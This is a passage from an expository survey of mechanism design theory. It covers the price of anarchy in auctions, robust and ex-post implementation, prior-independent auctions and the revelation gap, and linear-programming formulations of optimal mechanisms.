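Jackson proposed in 1992 that designers use only *bounded* mechanisms, in which every dominated message is dominated by an undominated one. This excludes endless chains of ever-better messages. He also showed that a designer who uses bounded mechanisms and assumes only that people avoid dominated messages can implement only strategy-proof rules, which already make truth-telling a dominant strategy.

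Defenders of the constructions reply that a general proof has to cover every setting, and that a particular problem may have a more natural solution. Abreu and Matsushima instead allowed a small probability of the wrong outcome. Under fairly mild conditions, a finite mechanism is then enough, and participants need only repeatedly discard strictly dominated strategies. But this can take many rounds of reasoning, and in an early experiment Sefton and Yavas found that such mechanisms sometimes performed poorly.

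Velez and Brown (2026), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, question whether every equilibrium has to be good, a requirement that even dominant-strategy mechanisms often fail. In a second-price auction where no value exceeds 100, it is an equilibrium for Alice always to bid 101 and everyone else to bid 0, even if Alice values the item least. Velez and Brown count only equilibria close to behaviour in which people choose more profitable messages more often, as they tend to do in experiments. Alice's rivals then bid their true values at least some of the time. If her value is 20 and she thinks a rival's might be 60, bidding 101 risks a loss of 40, so this equilibrium no longer counts.

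They prove that a direct mechanism passes their test under every common prior exactly when its decision rule is strategy-proof and *non-bossy*, meaning that any lie that changes the outcome makes the liar worse off. Top trading cycles passes. The second-price auction fails under some priors because a losing bidder who knows that a rival will bid 100 can raise that rival's price at no risk. When bidders think rivals could have a wider range of values, fewer lies are risk-free. This fits a common belief among experimental economists that dominant-strategy mechanisms work better when people do not know each other's values.

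### The price of anarchy

One can also measure how bad the equilibria are instead of removing the bad ones. The *price of anarchy* of an auction format is the smallest share of the maximum expected welfare achieved across all equilibria, numbers of bidders and priors. Some papers use the reciprocal. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the measure in 1999.

*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) shows how to bound the welfare loss in the worst equilibrium of a first-price auction without solving for any equilibrium. Let p be the highest bid in equilibrium, and consider a bidder with value v who bids v/2 instead. If this bid wins, she gains v/2. If it loses, she gains nothing, and p is at least v/2, so v/2 − p is at most zero. In both cases her payoff is at least v/2 − p.

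This inequality applies to the bidder with the highest value, V, and nobody else would lose money by bidding half their value. The bidders' payoffs from each switching alone to half their value therefore add up to at least V/2 − p. No bidder gains on average by switching, so the bidders' total equilibrium payoff averages at least E[V]/2 − E[p]. Welfare is the bidders' payoffs plus the seller's revenue, p, so expected welfare is at least E[V]/2, half the maximum of E[V].

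A random bid gives a better bound. Let the bidder draw a bid b between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v with density 1/(v − b), where e is about 2.718. The density integrates to ln(v/(v/e)) = 1, as it should. If the highest rival bid is q, and q lies in this range, her expected payoff is

∫ (v − b) × 1/(v − b) db from q to (1 − 1/e)v, which equals (1 − 1/e)v − q.

If q is higher, her payoff is zero, which is at least (1 − 1/e)v − q. Since q is at most p, her payoff is always at least (1 − 1/e)v − p. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so every equilibrium achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum expected welfare.

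Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, turned this reasoning into a general test. A mechanism is *(λ, μ)-smooth* if participants have deviations, chosen without knowing what the others are doing, whose total payoff is at least λ times the maximum welfare minus μ times the revenue. Every equilibrium then achieves at least λ/max(1, μ) of the maximum welfare. The first-price auction is (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth. The all-pay auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth, so each of its equilibria achieves at least 50% of the maximum welfare.

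The argument for one item does not assume independent values, so the 63% bound also holds for correlated values, and Syrgkanis found a correlated example that attains it. For independent values, *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) proved that the tight bound is 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%. Earlier work had placed it between 74.3% and 86.9%.

Jin and Lu described each equilibrium by its bid distributions instead of using smoothness. These distributions determine both the bidders' values and their strategies. Jin and Lu then changed the distributions step by step, never improving the ratio, until they reached the worst case. There, one bidder always has value 1 and faces a very large number of weak bidders, who each have little effect but together win often enough to reduce welfare.

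Inefficiency has the same cause in a smaller example from their paper. Alice's value is always 1 and Bob's is uniform between 0 and 1. No equilibrium is efficient, because Alice has to randomise. In one equilibrium, Bob bids 2/3 when his value is 3/4 and wins with probability 0.55. The expected welfare loss is still only about 3.7%.

### Many auctions at once

Online, different sellers often run separate auctions at the same time. Syrgkanis and Tardos point out that the revelation principle is of little use there, because no single organiser can collect everyone's types and run all the auctions.

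They prove that smoothness carries over from the individual auctions to the whole market if bidders' values are *fractionally subadditive*. This means that each bidder has one or more price lists for the items and values a bundle at its total on the list that gives the highest total. A collector who wants only one of two paintings, worth 100 and 80, has the lists (100, 0) and (0, 80). Values for a pair of shoes are not fractionally subadditive, because each shoe is worth little without the other.

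The proof of the bound for first-price auctions uses the bundle that a bidder would get in the welfare-maximising allocation and the list that gives its value. She can deviate by treating each item in the bundle as worth its entry on that list and drawing a random bid for it as before. Adding up the single-item inequalities gives the same bound of 63%. A bidder who doesn't know the others' values can't tell which bundle this is, but she can draw values for imaginary rivals from the prior and bid for the bundle she would get against them. If values are independent, this works equally well on average.

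Roughgarden and colleagues give an example showing that the bound cannot be higher. Two bidders each want one of two items, both worth 1, and may bid on only one. In one equilibrium, each picks an item at random and bids a random amount up to 1/2. Half the time they pick the same item and leave the other unsold, so expected welfare is 1.5 out of a possible 2. With n bidders and n items, the expected share of the maximum welfare falls towards 1 − 1/e as n grows.

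The general guarantee is weaker when auctions take place one after another. For buyers who value only the best item they win, it is λ/(μ + 1), or about 32% for first-price auctions.

### A limit for every simple auction

We can't check every possible auction format to see whether one does better than simultaneous first-price auctions, but Roughgarden's *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria* shows how to rule out whole classes of formats at once. It uses results on how many bits bidders must exchange to estimate the maximum welfare.

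One can prove that welfare of 100 is possible by exhibiting an allocation that achieves it, but proving that no allocation reaches 100 is much harder. Suppose that every equilibrium of some auction achieves more than half of the maximum welfare. Then any equilibrium with welfare of 50 proves that the maximum is below 100. This proof is short if the equilibrium can be described and checked with few bits. So where communication theory rules out a short proof, no auction can have both this welfare guarantee and equilibria that take few bits to describe and check.

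The argument needs an equilibrium that always exists and has a short description. Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, and Lipton and colleagues showed that every finite game also has an approximate equilibrium in which each player chooses at random from a short list of actions. The list's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible actions. Each bidder can check privately that no other action would do much better against the others' strategies, and then announce her expected value so that the others can add up the total.

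Descriptions stay short if the auction is *simple*, meaning roughly that the number of possible bids is less than doubly exponential in the number of items. With 30 items and whole-dollar bids of up to $100 on each, a bidder has about 10⁶⁰ possible bids but can write any one of them in 200 bits. In a direct mechanism, she would have to report her value for every bundle. The restriction is necessary because equilibria of a direct mechanism can achieve the maximum welfare, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* notes.

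The table gives Roughgarden's limits as shares of the maximum, for m items. Values are subadditive if two bundles are never worth more together than separately, and submodular if an extra item adds less value the more items a bidder already has.

| Bidders' values | Limit for every simple auction | Guarantee known for some simple auction |
|---|---|---|
| Any | About 1/√m | About 1/√m |
| Subadditive | 50% | 50% |
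| Fractionally subadditive | 63% | 63% |
| Submodular | 82% | 63% |

Simultaneous first-price auctions achieve the guarantees in the last three rows. In the second and third of these, no simple format has a better worst case, so a stronger guarantee requires more complicated bids. For submodular values, a better simple auction may exist. Communication theory cannot completely rule one out, because a protocol that uses few bits does slightly better than 63%.

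These limits apply to the worst approximate equilibrium, so a simple auction may still have a much better one. They also do not cover equilibria in which no bidder randomises. Such equilibria may not exist, but in simultaneous first-price auctions with known values, they maximise welfare whenever they do.

### What the measure leaves out

Because these bounds do not require anyone to compute an equilibrium, they remain useful for auctions in which finding one is PPAD-hard. They also rest on weak assumptions about the bidders. The 50% bound for a single item holds as long as no bidder would gain on average by switching to a bid of half their value. Roughgarden and colleagues extend the smoothness bounds to repeated auctions in which bidders never reach equilibrium but do at least as well on average as any fixed bid would have done.

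However, a worst case can be far from typical. When one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's is uniform between 0 and 2, the first-price equilibrium achieves about 98% of the maximum welfare. Comparing two formats by their proven bounds can also mislead if one of the bounds is loose. The guarantee for the first-price auction with independent values rose from 63% to 86.5% in about ten years because the proofs improved.

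The price of anarchy can also reverse the usual ranking of first-price and second-price auctions. If a bidder with value 0 always bids 1 and a bidder with value 1 always bids 0, their bids form an equilibrium of the second-price auction with zero welfare. The auction's price of anarchy is therefore zero, even though it also has an efficient equilibrium in dominant strategies. Syrgkanis and Tardos avoid this by assuming that nobody bids above their value, which is plausible for an isolated auction but excludes the overbidding that experimenters often observe.

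Welfare bounds also give little information about revenue, because payments cancel in the proof. If there is a single bidder whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, a first-price auction with no reserve achieves the maximum welfare but earns nothing, because the bidder wins with a bid of 0. The revenue-maximising price of 1/2 achieves only 75% of the maximum welfare.

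## How much must be known about the prior

To set the revenue-maximising price, a seller must know how buyers' values are distributed, and many Bayesian mechanisms require much more knowledge. The AGV payments are averages under the prior, and side bets extract a bidder's surplus only if the seller knows what each type believes. Robert Wilson criticised this dependence in 1987. Chung and Ely (2004), in *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, quote his complaint that game theorists treat one person's probability assessment of another's preferences as common knowledge. He wrote that the theory would approximate reality "only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions".

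### Mechanisms for every belief

Bergemann and Morris asked in *Robust mechanism design* (2005) what a designer can achieve without assuming anything about beliefs. They split a type into two parts. A person's *payoff type* determines what the outcomes are worth, and the rest describes what they believe about the others, including the others' beliefs. A *type space* lists the combinations that can occur. Standard models use a very small type space, with only one belief for each payoff type. Neeman's objection to full surplus extraction came from adding a second belief for the same value.

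A designer who wants a mechanism with a suitable Bayes–Nash equilibrium on every type space can use an EPIC mechanism, which works whatever participants believe. She could also ask participants about their beliefs and let the payments depend on the answers. Bergemann and Morris prove that this achieves nothing more than an EPIC mechanism can if the goal specifies a single outcome for every profile of payoff types. The same holds if the goal specifies only the decision, utility is quasilinear and the designer may choose any payments.

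The case with free payments follows from a short argument. Fix one person i and a profile t₋ᵢ of the others' payoff types. Some type space contains, for every payoff type of i, a version of i who is certain that the others' payoff types are t₋ᵢ. None of these versions may gain by imitating another. Because they are certain, their expected payoffs are their payoffs at t₋ᵢ, so these conditions are the EPIC inequalities for i at t₋ᵢ. The designer can therefore charge i the same payments whenever the others report t₋ᵢ. Repeating this for every t₋ᵢ and every person gives an EPIC mechanism in which nobody has to report beliefs.

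The last step can fail if payments must sum to zero. Person 1's payments come from a situation in which person 1 is certain about person 2, while person 2's payments come from a different situation, so the two need not sum to zero. Bergemann and Morris show that in some environments with a balanced budget, a designer can achieve a goal on every type space even though no EPIC mechanism achieves it.

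### How little EPIC may allow

VCG and other useful mechanisms satisfy EPIC when values are private, but EPIC may rule out almost every mechanism when values are interdependent and signals have several parts. *The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) proves that for nearly all valuation functions of this kind, the only EPIC decision rules without lotteries are constant, meaning that the designer must choose the same alternative whatever people report.

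To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose two residents are deciding whether to build a road. Resident 1 has a signal (x₁, y₁) and values the road at x₁ + y₁x₂. Resident 2 has a signal (x₂, y₂) and values it at x₂ + y₂x₁. All four numbers are positive. We can think of x as what a resident has learned about the road and y as the weight she gives to her neighbour's information.

EPIC requires that, for each report by resident 2, the town builds when resident 1's value exceeds some threshold p₁(x₂, y₂). Likewise, resident 2's value must exceed a threshold p₂(x₁, y₁). On the border between building and not building, both residents must be exactly at their thresholds. Now raise y₁ by a small amount δ. To keep resident 1 at her threshold, x₁ must fall by x₂δ. Resident 2's value then falls by x₂y₂δ, so p₂ must fall by the same amount. If p₂ rises at rate A with x₁ and at rate B with y₁, this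 means

B = x₂(A − y₂).

A and B depend only on resident 1's signal, so they stay constant as we move along the border by changing only resident 2's signal. Resident 2's value x₂ + y₂x₁ must stay at p₂, so y₂ rises at a constant rate as x₂ falls. But then x₂(A − y₂) is a quadratic function of x₂ and cannot stay equal to B. No smooth border is possible, so the town cannot respond to the reports at all.

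This contradiction would not arise if each signal were a single number, because a resident would then have no trade-off between two parts of her signal. The general proof likewise shows that certain rates of substitution between parts of a signal would have to be the same for every participant, which is rarely true.

Auctions escape the theorem because it assumes that at least two people care about the choice between any two outcomes. When a seller offers one painting, only Alice cares whether Alice gets it or nobody does. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, constructs EPIC auctions for this case, but they often leave the item unsold. Suppose each of two buyers has a private component pᵢ and a common component cᵢ, all uniform between 0 and 1, and values the item at pᵢ + c₁ + c₂. Buyer 1 should win whenever p₁ exceeds p₂, but the seller can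 only distinguish buyer 1's types by the total p₁ + c₁. To be sure that buyer 1 has the higher value, the seller must require p₁ + c₁ > 1 + p₂, since c₁ might be as high as 1. Buyer 1 then pays 1 + p₂ + c₂, and the same rule applies to buyer 2 with the names exchanged.

In this example, the auction sells the item only one time in three, and no value exceeds 3, so its expected welfare is less than 1. No EPIC auction that sells only to the buyer with the higher value is more efficient. Giving the item to a buyer chosen at random, however, yields expected welfare of 1.5. A designer who cares about average welfare may therefore do better to ignore the reports, even when she could use them.

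*Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) weakens EPIC slightly, requiring only that each strategy be optimal given the information the mechanism reveals. It gives an example in which this weaker condition avoids the impossibility.

### Why a cautious seller might choose dominance

Wilson's criticism does not by itself justify dominant-strategy mechanisms. Chung and Ely point out that a seller who knows less has reason to ask more questions, which would complicate the mechanism. They look for conditions under which the extra questions are useless. Their seller trusts her estimate of how values are distributed, perhaps from earlier auctions, but knows nothing about bidders' beliefs. She judges each mechanism by its expected revenue under the worst possible beliefs. A DSIC auction in which no bidder ever loses by taking part has the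 same expected revenue whatever bidders believe, so Chung and Ely ask whether any other mechanism has a better worst case.

In the example, bidder 1 values an item at 4 or 9, and bidder 2 values it at 5 or 11. The table gives the probability of each case and the best DSIC auction of this kind.

| | Bidder 1 has value 4 | Bidder 1 has value 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2 has value 11 | 0.3: bidder 2 buys for 11 | 0.1: bidder 2 buys for 11 |
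| Bidder 2 has value 5 | 0.3: no sale | 0.3: bidder 1 buys for 9 |

This auction earns 7.1 on average. If the seller were sure that bidders shared her prior, side bets would let her extract the whole surplus of 8.6. But suppose that when bidder 1 has value 4, he thinks bidder 2's value is high with probability 2/5, rather than the 1/2 that the table implies. When he has value 9, he uses the correct probability, 1/4.

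Under these beliefs, the seller cannot profit from a bet with the low type of bidder 1 about bidder 2's value. The low type believes that bidder 2's value is high with probability 2/5, which is the true probability across both types of bidder 1. The seller therefore cannot gain by making a bet with both types if the low type would accept it. If she gains from the low type, the bet must favour the high type, who will also take it, and her loss to the high type cancels the gain.

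The seller also cannot use a bet to sell to the low type when bidder 2's value is 5. The low type expects to get the item with probability 3/5 and will pay at most 12/5 on average. A high type who pretended to be low would expect to get an item worth 9 with probability 3/4, so deterring the lie requires an expected payment of at least 27/4 under the high type's beliefs. The 2/5 in the low type's belief is again the average over both types, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. The seller's true average receipt r from the low type must therefore satisfy 0.6r + 0.4 × 27/4 ≤ 12/5, so r is at most −1/2, which means she would have to pay the low type to take the item.

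Chung and Ely construct such beliefs in general by giving each type the average of the seller's forecasts for all types with at least that value. If the distribution of values is regular, in a sense that extends Myerson's condition to correlated values, no mechanism earns more under these beliefs than the best DSIC auction, so no mechanism has a better worst case. *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (Chen and Li, 2018) extends the argument beyond single-item auctions. Besides regularity, the extension requires a condition on the shortest paths between types, which also determine truthful payments.

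The result is weaker outside the regular case. Chung and Ely give a distribution for which no belief about the bidders would make a DSIC auction optimal, so a seller maximising expected revenue would never choose one. Even in the regular case, a DSIC auction that achieves the best worst-case revenue can still be improved on. Suppose bidders 1 and 2 disagree about bidder 3's value. The seller could run the same auction, let bidders 1 and 2 bet on bidder 3's report, and keep a small fee. All the bidders would have the same reason to report honestly as before, and revenue would be higher whenever a bet took place and never lower. *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2019), a comment on Chung and Ely's article, also discusses side bets.

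### Knowing a single average

Suppose instead that the bidders know the prior but the seller knows only one statistic, such as the average winning price in past second-price auctions. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, published in October 2026 by Bachrach and four co-authors, shows that this seller also loses nothing in the worst case by using a dominant-strategy mechanism. Unlike the equivalence under a known prior, this result concerns only the highest revenue a seller can guarantee.

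The proof uses an *equal-revenue distribution*. For a number a between 0 and 1, let a value exceed x with probability a/x for every x from a up to 1, and let it equal exactly 1 with the remaining probability a. A seller facing one buyer then earns a from every price p between a and 1, since p × a/p = a. The virtual value shows what this means for auctions. Below 1, we have 1 − F(x) = a/x and f(x) = a/x², so

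c(x) = x − (a/x)/(a/x²) = 0.

Only a bidder with a value of exactly 1 has a positive virtual value, which is 1. The maximum expected revenue is therefore the probability that at least one of the n bidders has that value, which is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. A second-price auction without a reserve earns this much because it sells to such a bidder whenever there is one.

Now suppose the seller knows that the second-highest value averages η. A second-price auction earns exactly η under every prior consistent with this. The seller cannot guarantee more, because one of those priors is the equal-revenue distribution with 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ = η (for two bidders and η = 0.36, a = 0.2). Even a seller who knew that this was the prior would earn only η, so asking the bidders about the prior would not raise the guarantee.

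If the seller knows the average highest value instead, a plain second-price auction is no longer best. Suppose there are two bidders and the highest value averages 0.5. In the worst case for the plain auction, each value is 1 with probability 0.293 and otherwise 0. The auction earns money only if both values are 1, so expected revenue is about 0.086. A fixed reserve would earn more in this case but could earn little if values were often just below it. A randomly drawn reserve reduces that risk. The best distribution of reserves guarantees expected revenue of about 0.2095, and the worst case is again an equal-revenue distribution, with a ≈ 0.111.

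In this example, a seller who knows both averages should use the plain auction if the second-highest value averages more than 0.2095, and a random reserve if it averages less. When the seller knows only one of the averages, the equivalence also holds for correlated values, as long as the seller doesn't know the correlation. The seller in Crémer and McLean's model knew the correlation exactly and so gained from Bayesian side bets.

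These guarantees are absolute amounts, so they are most sensitive to priors under which there is little to earn. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* compares this aim with two others for a seller who knows only that one buyer's value lies between 1 and some maximum. If the maximum is 10, the best pricing rule for each aim is as follows.

| Aim | Price | Lowest revenue | Lowest share of the optimum | Largest shortfall |
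|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the lowest revenue | 1 | 1 | 10% | 9 |
| Raise the lowest share | Random, from 1 to 10 | 0.30 | 30% | 6.97 |
| Reduce the largest shortfall | Random, from 3.68 to 10 | 0 | 0% | 3.68 |

Computer scientists usually prefer the share of the optimum because it is meaningful even when nobody knows whether the item is worth cents or millions.

### Learning from past values

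A natural way to learn a prior is to observe values drawn from it, and even one value is useful. Suppose a seller faces a single buyer, has one past value from the same distribution, and posts it as the price. If the distribution is regular, she earns at least half of what she could earn if she knew it.

To prove this, let R(q) be the revenue from the price that the buyer accepts with probability q. Regularity means that R is concave. A price drawn from the buyer's own distribution is accepted with a probability that is uniform between 0 and 1, so average revenue is the area under the curve. Because the curve is concave, it lies on or above the triangle that joins its highest point to the two ends of the base. The base has length 1, so the triangle's area is half the maximum revenue. For a value uniform between 0 and 1, R(q) = q(1 − q), the area is 1/6 and the maximum is 1/4, so the seller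 earns two thirds of the optimum on average.

In a second-price auction with two bidders, each bid acts as a sampled price for the other bidder. If the bidders' values are drawn independently from the same regular distribution, the auction therefore earns at least half of the optimal revenue without any past data. With n such bidders, it earns at least a 1 − 1/n fraction of the optimal revenue. The best guarantee of any truthful auction for two bidders is not known exactly, but *Robustness in Mechanism Design* reports that it lies between 52.5% and 55.6% of the optimal revenue.

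The seller needs more samples to earn a share 1 − ε of the optimal revenue when ε is small. *Non-revelation Mechanism Design* (Hartline and Taggart, 2018) reports a bound by Devanur and colleagues for truthful auctions with n bidders. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about n²/ε⁴ samples are enough, where each sample contains one value from every bidder's distribution. Halving ε multiplies this number by 16. The bound assumes single-parameter types, independent values and regular distributions. It also assumes that a seller who can serve a group of bidders can serve any subset of it. Without this last assumption, Hartline and Taggart prove that about n⁵/ε⁸ samples are enough. In either case, fewer may be enough.

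Some condition on the prior, such as regularity, is necessary. Suppose a buyer values an item at 1 with probability 0.999 and at 1,000,000 otherwise. The best price is 1,000,000, which earns 1,000 on average. But a hundred samples have only about a 10% chance of including the high value, and if they don't, the best price for the sampled values is 1.

Value samples can also help to analyse auctions that are not truthful. In *Learning Utilities and Equilibria in Non-Truthful Auctions*, Fu and Lin (2020) show that about n/ε² samples are enough to estimate every bidder's expected payoff to within ε in a first-price auction with n bidders, if values are independent and have an upper limit. This many samples are also necessary, apart from logarithmic factors. The estimates hold simultaneously for all strategies in which a higher value never leads to a lower bid. Without this restriction, two strategies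 could agree on every sampled value but differ everywhere else, and no finite sample would distinguish them. An analyst can use the estimates to identify approximate equilibria, and the same number of samples is enough to compute one in polynomial time.

### When the data are equilibrium bids

In a truthful auction, bids equal values, so past bids give the seller samples of bidders' values. In a first-price auction, bidders bid below their values by an amount that depends on the prior and on the rules. A seller who wants to change the rules has to infer how the same people would bid under the new ones. That inference requires past bids to have been in equilibrium, and Fu and Lin note that they may not have been. Bidders who expect to return also have a reason to influence what the seller learns.

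Hartline and Taggart design auctions that make this inference easier. They consider markets such as online advertising, in which each auction brings together one random member from each of n populations. Their mechanism combines T auctions and ranks each bidder only among the T bidders from the same population. It then treats each bidder as having the average value for their rank.

Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1 in a weak population and between 0 and 2 in a strong one, and T is 3. The average values by rank are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for the weak bidders and 1.5, 1 and 0.5 for the strong ones. If the highest weak bidder meets the lowest strong bidder, the weak bidder wins, because 0.75 exceeds 0.5. Winners may still pay their bids. In an ordinary first-price auction, a strong bidder would bid less aggressively than a weak one and might lose to a weak bidder with a lower value. In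 this mechanism, each person competes for rank with people from the same distribution, and the only equilibrium ranks them correctly by value.

In Hartline and Taggart's mechanism, the designer needs only the average value for each rank, which she can estimate from earlier bids. The fraction of the optimal welfare or revenue lost is at most proportional to the cube root of n/T, so halving this bound requires combining eight times as many auctions. The mechanism can therefore come close to the optimum without truthful bidding, but only if similar bidders appear often and the designer can link decisions across auctions.

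### The revelation gap

The revelation principle fails when participants know the prior and the designer does not, as the first-price auction showed. *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)* (Feng and Hartline, 2018) introduced the *revelation gap* to measure how much a designer loses by using only truthful mechanisms in this situation.

A mechanism's performance can be measured as a share of what the best mechanism tailored to the actual prior would achieve. For a given set of possible priors, let ρ be the largest share that a single mechanism can guarantee under every prior in the set, and let ρ′ be the largest share that a single truthful mechanism can guarantee. Feng and Hartline define the gap as ρ/ρ′, so a gap of 1 means that requiring truthfulness does not lower the guarantee. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* instead uses 1 − ρ′/ρ,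 which ranges from 0 to 1.

If the possible priors include ones that put all probability on a single profile of types, a mechanism that is BIC under every prior is also DSIC. Similarly, if participation is worthwhile on average under every prior, it is worthwhile for every profile of types. A mechanism with non-truthful equilibria does not have to meet these strong conditions, because its participants can change their strategies when the prior changes.

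#### Bidders with budgets

Feng and Hartline study single-item auctions that aim for high welfare when all bidders have the same known budget and draw their values independently from one distribution. If the distribution function is concave, an all-pay auction maximises expected welfare among mechanisms that satisfy the budget and do not pay bidders. Running this auction requires no information about the prior.

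For example, let two bidders have values uniform between 0 and 5.5 and a budget of 1. In equilibrium, a bidder with value v below 2 bids v²/11, and a bidder with a higher value bids the full budget. The bidder with the higher value wins unless both values exceed 2, in which case a coin toss decides. The cut-off of 2 depends on the bidders knowing the prior, and a different prior could move it even under the same rules.

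A truthful mechanism cannot do quite as well here. With two bidders, a mechanism that is truthful under all priors of this kind must again be DSIC and satisfy ex post participation, so it cannot charge a bidder whose report leaves them no chance of winning. An all-pay auction charges every bidder, so it makes fuller use of the budgets. Feng and Hartline find the best DSIC mechanism for this example. The all-pay auction achieves 1.013 times as much welfare, so the revelation gap is at least 1.013.

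The loss is at most a factor of e, about 2.72, because a truthful *clinching auction* always achieves at least 1/e of the optimum. This auction sells lottery tickets for the item at a rising price, and a bidder gets tickets when the rivals no longer demand them all. With bounds of 1.013 and e, the loss could be negligible or large. Feng and Hartline note that the lower bound comes from an easy case, since even a free lottery between two bidders with uniformly distributed values achieves three quarters of the welfare possible without budgets.

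#### Pricing from one sample

*Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (Feng, Hartline and Li, 2021) studies revenue for the earlier case of a seller with one buyer and one past value s. The buyer knows the prior but not s. In the paper's mechanism, she bids b and gets the item if b exceeds s. Whether or not she wins, she pays a fixed fraction of the smaller of b and s. The table compares the share of optimal revenue that this mechanism guarantees with a limit on what truthful mechanisms can guarantee. A distribution has a *monotone hazard rate* if f/(1 − F) never falls as the value rises, as is true of uniform, normal and exponential distributions.

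| Possible priors | Truthful mechanisms guarantee at most | The bidding mechanism guarantees at least |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 51% | 54% |
| Monotone hazard rate | 65% | 77% |

For monotone hazard rates, an even simpler mechanism also guarantees 77%. The buyer must accept or reject a price of 0.824s before seeing s. She accepts if her value is at least 0.824 times the average of s, which she knows because she knows the prior. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, she accepts when her value is at least 0.412. The seller earns 0.588 × 0.412, or about 0.242, which is 97% of the optimum. Posting s as a price earns only 67%. The drawback is that a buyer with value 0.5, who gains on average by accepting, may have to pay as much as 0.824.

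#### Trade between a buyer and a seller

The gap is largest in bilateral trade. The benchmark is the highest expected gain from trade that any Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC) mechanism can achieve with voluntary participation and no deficit on average. No truthful mechanism that has to work for every prior can guarantee any positive fraction of this benchmark.

*Robustness in Mechanism Design* proves this by contradiction. The mechanism must be DSIC, never make either side worse off, and never run a deficit. Suppose it also brought about every profitable trade with probability at least ρ > 0, and consider a buyer's value v and a seller's cost c for which this probability is exactly ρ. If the buyer reported a value just above c, trade would still occur with probability at least ρ. The average payment per trade could be only slightly more than c, because a buyer who really had that value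 must not lose. Honest reporting must therefore give the buyer an expected gain of at least ρ(v − c), and the same reasoning applies to the seller. Their combined gain would be at least 2ρ(v − c), but trade creates only ρ(v − c), so the mechanism would run a deficit.

A *random-proposer* mechanism avoids this problem. A coin toss selects the buyer or the seller to propose a price, which the other side can accept or reject. The designer needs no prior, and the proposer needs only a belief about the other side's value. This mechanism always achieves at least half of the benchmark. A proposer who knows the prior does at least as well by naming the best price as under any other mechanism in which the other side takes part voluntarily. Each side therefore gets at least its benchmark payoff when it proposes, which happens half the time.

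Suppose both values are uniform between 0 and 1. In the random-proposer mechanism, a buyer with value v offers v/2 when chosen to propose, and a seller with value c asks (1 + c)/2. The expected gain from trade is 8/64, compared with 9/64 for the best Bayesian mechanism. A posted price of 1/2 also achieves 8/64. But if both values were uniform between 0 and 0.4, a price of 1/2 would prevent all trade, while the random-proposer mechanism would still achieve 8/9 of the best Bayesian mechanism's gain.

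#### Asking for the prior

If participants know the prior, the designer could also ask them for it and check their answers against one another. Economists have designed such mechanisms that come arbitrarily close to the optimum for any prior. By the definition of the revelation gap, these mechanisms would often count as the best non-truthful ones. Feng and Hartline regard them as fragile and impractical because they rely too literally on the assumption of Bayes–Nash equilibrium. The checks depend on everyone holding exactly the same prior, the kind of assumption Wilson wanted to weaken.

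A seller with a single buyer cannot learn about the prior from other buyers. Feng and colleagues prove that in this case no mechanism that uses one sample, truthful or not, can guarantee more than about 93% of the optimal revenue, even if the seller knows that values are uniform over some range.

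## Computing the best mechanism

A designer who knows the prior exactly still has to find the mechanism that performs best under it. For one item and independent private values, Myerson's virtual values give this mechanism. Most other problems have no known formula, so the designer has to search for the best mechanism by computer. This search can be easier when the designer doesn't require dominant strategies.

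### The design problem as a linear program

A *linear program* is the problem of choosing numbers to maximise a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within given limits. Computers can solve it in time polynomial in its size.

Suppose a seller has one item, and the bidders' types are independent and take finitely many values. By the revelation principle, the seller only has to choose two numbers for each bidder i and each profile t of reported types: i's chance of winning, xᵢ(t), and i's payment, pᵢ(t). If f(t) is the probability of profile t, expected revenue is

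Σₜ f(t) Σᵢ pᵢ(t).

The seller maximises this subject to three kinds of constraint. In every profile, the chances of winning must be non-negative and add up to at most 1. Honest bidders must not expect to lose by taking part. And honesty must be at least as good as any lie. Under DSIC, this last condition means that

tᵢxᵢ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) ≥ tᵢxᵢ(r, t₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(r, t₋ᵢ)

for every bidder i, true type tᵢ, false report r and list t₋ᵢ of the rivals' types. Under BIC, the inequality only has to hold on average over t₋ᵢ. The types and probabilities are known numbers, so all these conditions are limits on weighted sums of the variables.

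With 10 bidders and 5 types each, a bidder has 5 × 4 = 20 possible lies, so there are 200 in total. BIC requires one inequality for each lie, while DSIC requires one for each lie under each of the 5⁹ = 1,953,125 combinations of rivals' types.

| | BIC, interim participation | DSIC, ex post participation |
|---|---|---|
| Type profiles | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |
| Incentive constraints | 200 | 390,625,000 |
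| Participation constraints | 50 | 97,656,250 |

With only two bidders, the numbers of incentive constraints would be 40 and 200, so the enormous gap comes from the number of participants.

The Bayesian program still has nearly 98 million chances of winning and as many payments. But its incentive and participation constraints depend only on each type's interim chance of winning, Qᵢ(tᵢ), and interim payment, Tᵢ(tᵢ). Economists call these averages the *reduced form* of the mechanism. The seller can use them as the variables, which leaves 50 chances and 50 payments. *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (Mertzanidis and Terzoglou, 2024) points out that the payments cause no difficulty, because the seller can charge each type its interim payment whatever the others report. The seller can't use the reduced form this way under DSIC, because the constraints compare payoffs separately for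 each combination of rivals' types.

### Which averages are possible

The interim chances of winning need more care, because the seller might promise the same item to two people. Suppose there are two bidders, each equally likely to have a high or low type, and a high type wins with probability 0.8 and a low type with probability 0.1. The item would then go to a high type 80% of the time, but at least one bidder has a high type only 75% of the time. So no auction has these interim chances, even though the seller would sell the item only 90% of the time.

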